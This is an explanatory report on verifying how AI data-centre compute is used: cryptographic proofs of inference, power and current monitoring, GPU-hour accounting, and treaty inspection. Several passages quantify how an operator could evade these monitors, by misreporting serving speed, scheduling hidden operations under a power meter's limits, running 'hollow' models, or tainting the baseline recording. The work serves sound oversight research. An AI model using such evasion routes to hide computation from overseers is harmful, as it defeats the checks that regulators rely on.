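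The example site shows how hard the last two are. In FlashProve's benchmark, an ordinary serving program read between 7,900 and 10,300 tokens a second per GPU, depending on the load. At the lower speed, 6 trillion tokens take 211,000 of the site's 240,000 daily GPU-hours. At the higher speed, they take 162,000. An operator who runs the software at the higher speed but reports the lower one appears to have 29,000 spare GPU-hours a day but actually has 78,000. With those, the operator could repeat the training of Llama-3.1-405B, which took Meta about 31 million GPU-hours, in about 13 months. The proofs don't help determine the real speed, because they don't show how long the serving took or which chips did it.

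Mathematics doesn't make counting the chips any easier. Inspectors can compare serial numbers with the manufacturer's sales records, but someone also has to look for buildings the operator never declared. Ignoring small sites is risky because progress in distributed training may let a developer combine many small clusters for one large run, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns.

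### Measuring the chips from outside

A regulator could look for hidden computation by metering the power supply, since every operation uses energy. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden computation a perfect meter could not rule out. The energy per operation varies. On an Nvidia A100, a 16-bit operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the numbers involved, so the regulator has to allow for the higher figure. An operator who arranges the declared work to use the lower figure saves 1.09 picojoules per operation. A hidden 8-bit operation can take as little as 0.51 picojoules, so each declared operation frees enough energy for about two hidden ones.

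The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. If h is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses, the most that the operator can hide is the smaller of

2.14h + 0.26 and 2(1 − h)

measured in units of the chip's full 16-bit capacity. The 0.26 allows for uncertainty about the power that an idle chip draws, and the 2 is there because the A100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The worst case for the regulator is h = 0.42, where both expressions are about 1.16. The meter then can't rule out more hidden operations than the chip could perform if it did 16-bit work all day. At h = 0.9 the limit falls to 0.2, and at h = 1 it is zero, so a rule that operators must keep their chips busy with declared work would help a lot.

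The limit of 1.16 is for an operator who can achieve every favourable condition at once. A schedule that Kimpson and colleagues designed to match the expected energy hides at least 0.41. If the regulator can impose further restrictions, such as rerunning the declared work at the chip's observed operating point, the limit drops to 0.059. These figures come from experiments on A100s, whose clock speed the researchers couldn't control, and may be quite different for newer chips or whole data centres.

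The calculation also assumes that the declared work took place, which proofs can confirm but a power meter can't. Kimpson and colleagues point out that combining proofs with a power meter can still fail if the approved model is "hollow", meaning that it looks large but does only a small model's work. The operator can then use the time saved for something else. A regulator can guard against this by examining the weights before approving the model, but the developer of a closed model may refuse.

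A more detailed electrical signal reveals more about what a chip is doing. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to a supply cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current while the chip was idle and while it served a model. A program learned the patterns of these permitted activities and flagged recordings that didn't match. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. In a test of continuous monitoring, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary requests, typically within 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

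These results are better than the power study would suggest, partly because recognising unfamiliar activity is easier than estimating how many operations took place. But the test used one GPU and a model with 168 million weights, and nobody tuned the disguises against this program. The recording of permitted work is also a weak point. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold, the program missed all the training in one test where a training process shared the GPU with a serving process. It showed no sign of a fault and still recognised undisguised training more than 99% of the time, so a simple test would not have exposed the problem. Inspectors would have to control what the chip does during the recording. At a site that makes proofs, they would have to record that activity too, or the program would probably flag it as unfamiliar.

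All these additions require trusting hardware and people again. Inspectors have to count the chips, seal the meters and guard the cables, and the regulator has to believe the manufacturer's figures for the chips' speed. Each declared answer can still be proved correct without trusting the hardware, but proving that the operator kept the rule now depends on that trust.

### Accounting for a whole company

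Most AI companies do far more than serve customers. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log all its GPU-hours, sort them by purpose and publish the totals, for example every two weeks. An outside auditor would then check them. In their example of a company that is not yet holding back its AI development, serving customers uses 19% of the computing, and research to make models more capable uses 64%. Proofs of the answers sent to customers would therefore cover less than a fifth of that company's computing.

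Proving which models the company ran internally wouldn't show why it ran them either. Dean and Larsen count coding agents as internal inference, along with the practice answers that models generate during reinforcement learning. An approved model could generate a million such answers, each with a valid proof, and the company could then use them to train the model's successor.

Dean and Larsen think basic logs are too easy to cheat on to rely on for a slowdown, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. On a cluster of 100,000 H100s, 6% is 6,000 GPUs. If the company used all of them for hidden training, it could repeat the Llama-3.1-405B run in about seven months. That error might be acceptable for slowing a company down, but it would be too large for a ban on training models that large.

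### How policy researchers rate the methods

Ansari's taxonomy, from September 2026, rates 20 ways to govern the use of trained models. It rates zero-knowledge proofs of inference as "requires R&D", or roughly 5 to 10 years away, because proofs for the largest models took far too much computation. None of the four vendors surveyed offered such proofs. Hardware attestation is rated "near-term", or two to three years away. Metering the power used by individual requests, a physical measurement that might supplement proofs, has the lowest rating, "speculative".

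The taxonomy predates FlashProve. Its vendor evidence dates from 22 May 2026, more than five months before FlashProve's release, and its statement that demonstrations exist for small models is out of date. The objection about overhead still holds if every answer must be proved, but much less if a regulator checks only a sample. FlashProve is a prototype, so a rating of several years until a dependable service exists remains plausible, though 10 years now looks too long. Ansari assigned the ratings alone, and a second rater who checked seven of them agreed on five. The taxonomy also finds that none of the 20 methods is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself, which matters more for treaties.

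The 2025 treaty studies focus on other tools. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification that could work largely independently: security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, analogue sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Zero-knowledge proofs are not one of the six. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually become confident in such a system. Until research makes substantial progress, though, they think operators could probably get around the technical layers. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that picks loyal staff.

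In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) examine how states could verify several possible agreements. They make pessimistic assumptions about the technology and the politics so that their conclusions hold up in bad conditions, according to IAPS, a think tank whose staff contributed to the study. They also stress that states may not be able to reach an agreement at all unless they can verify it.

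David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, writes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that because the tools aren't ready, a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. With better verification, the data centres could run again.

### Proofs, attestation or inspection

The best argument for cryptographic proofs is that rivals can use them without showing each other their secrets. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) makes this case for new verification tools in general. Suppose the United States and China each had to show that their data centres serve only approved models. With attestation, China would have to trust keys that an American company put into the chips, and the United States would have to trust that Chinese engineers with physical access to the chips had not extracted those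 keys. Rerunning a sample of the work avoids this problem but requires the weights. Baker and colleagues propose small computing clusters that both sides physically guard, but a single leak from one could give a rival the model. With a proof, each side can keep its weights to itself and check the other's claims on its own machines.

The other methods need less computing and cover more activity. Attestation slows a model by a few percent, and rerunning an answer usually takes less computing than producing it did. Both can work with long texts and, if the rerun allows for rounding, with the software that providers already use. Network taps and current probes can also detect undeclared activity. In the discussion under *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, one participant suggests reading randomly chosen optical links, so that the operator can't predict which traffic the inspectors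 will see.

A treaty would need inspectors and sealed equipment in the data centre anyway, to deal with undeclared work. The inspectors could also rerun samples of the declared work, which makes proofs less necessary. But the machine that reruns the work has to hold the model's weights, unlike a power meter or a current probe. Proofs are therefore worth their extra computation mainly where the weights are so valuable that neither side would let them into a room that the other side helps to guard.
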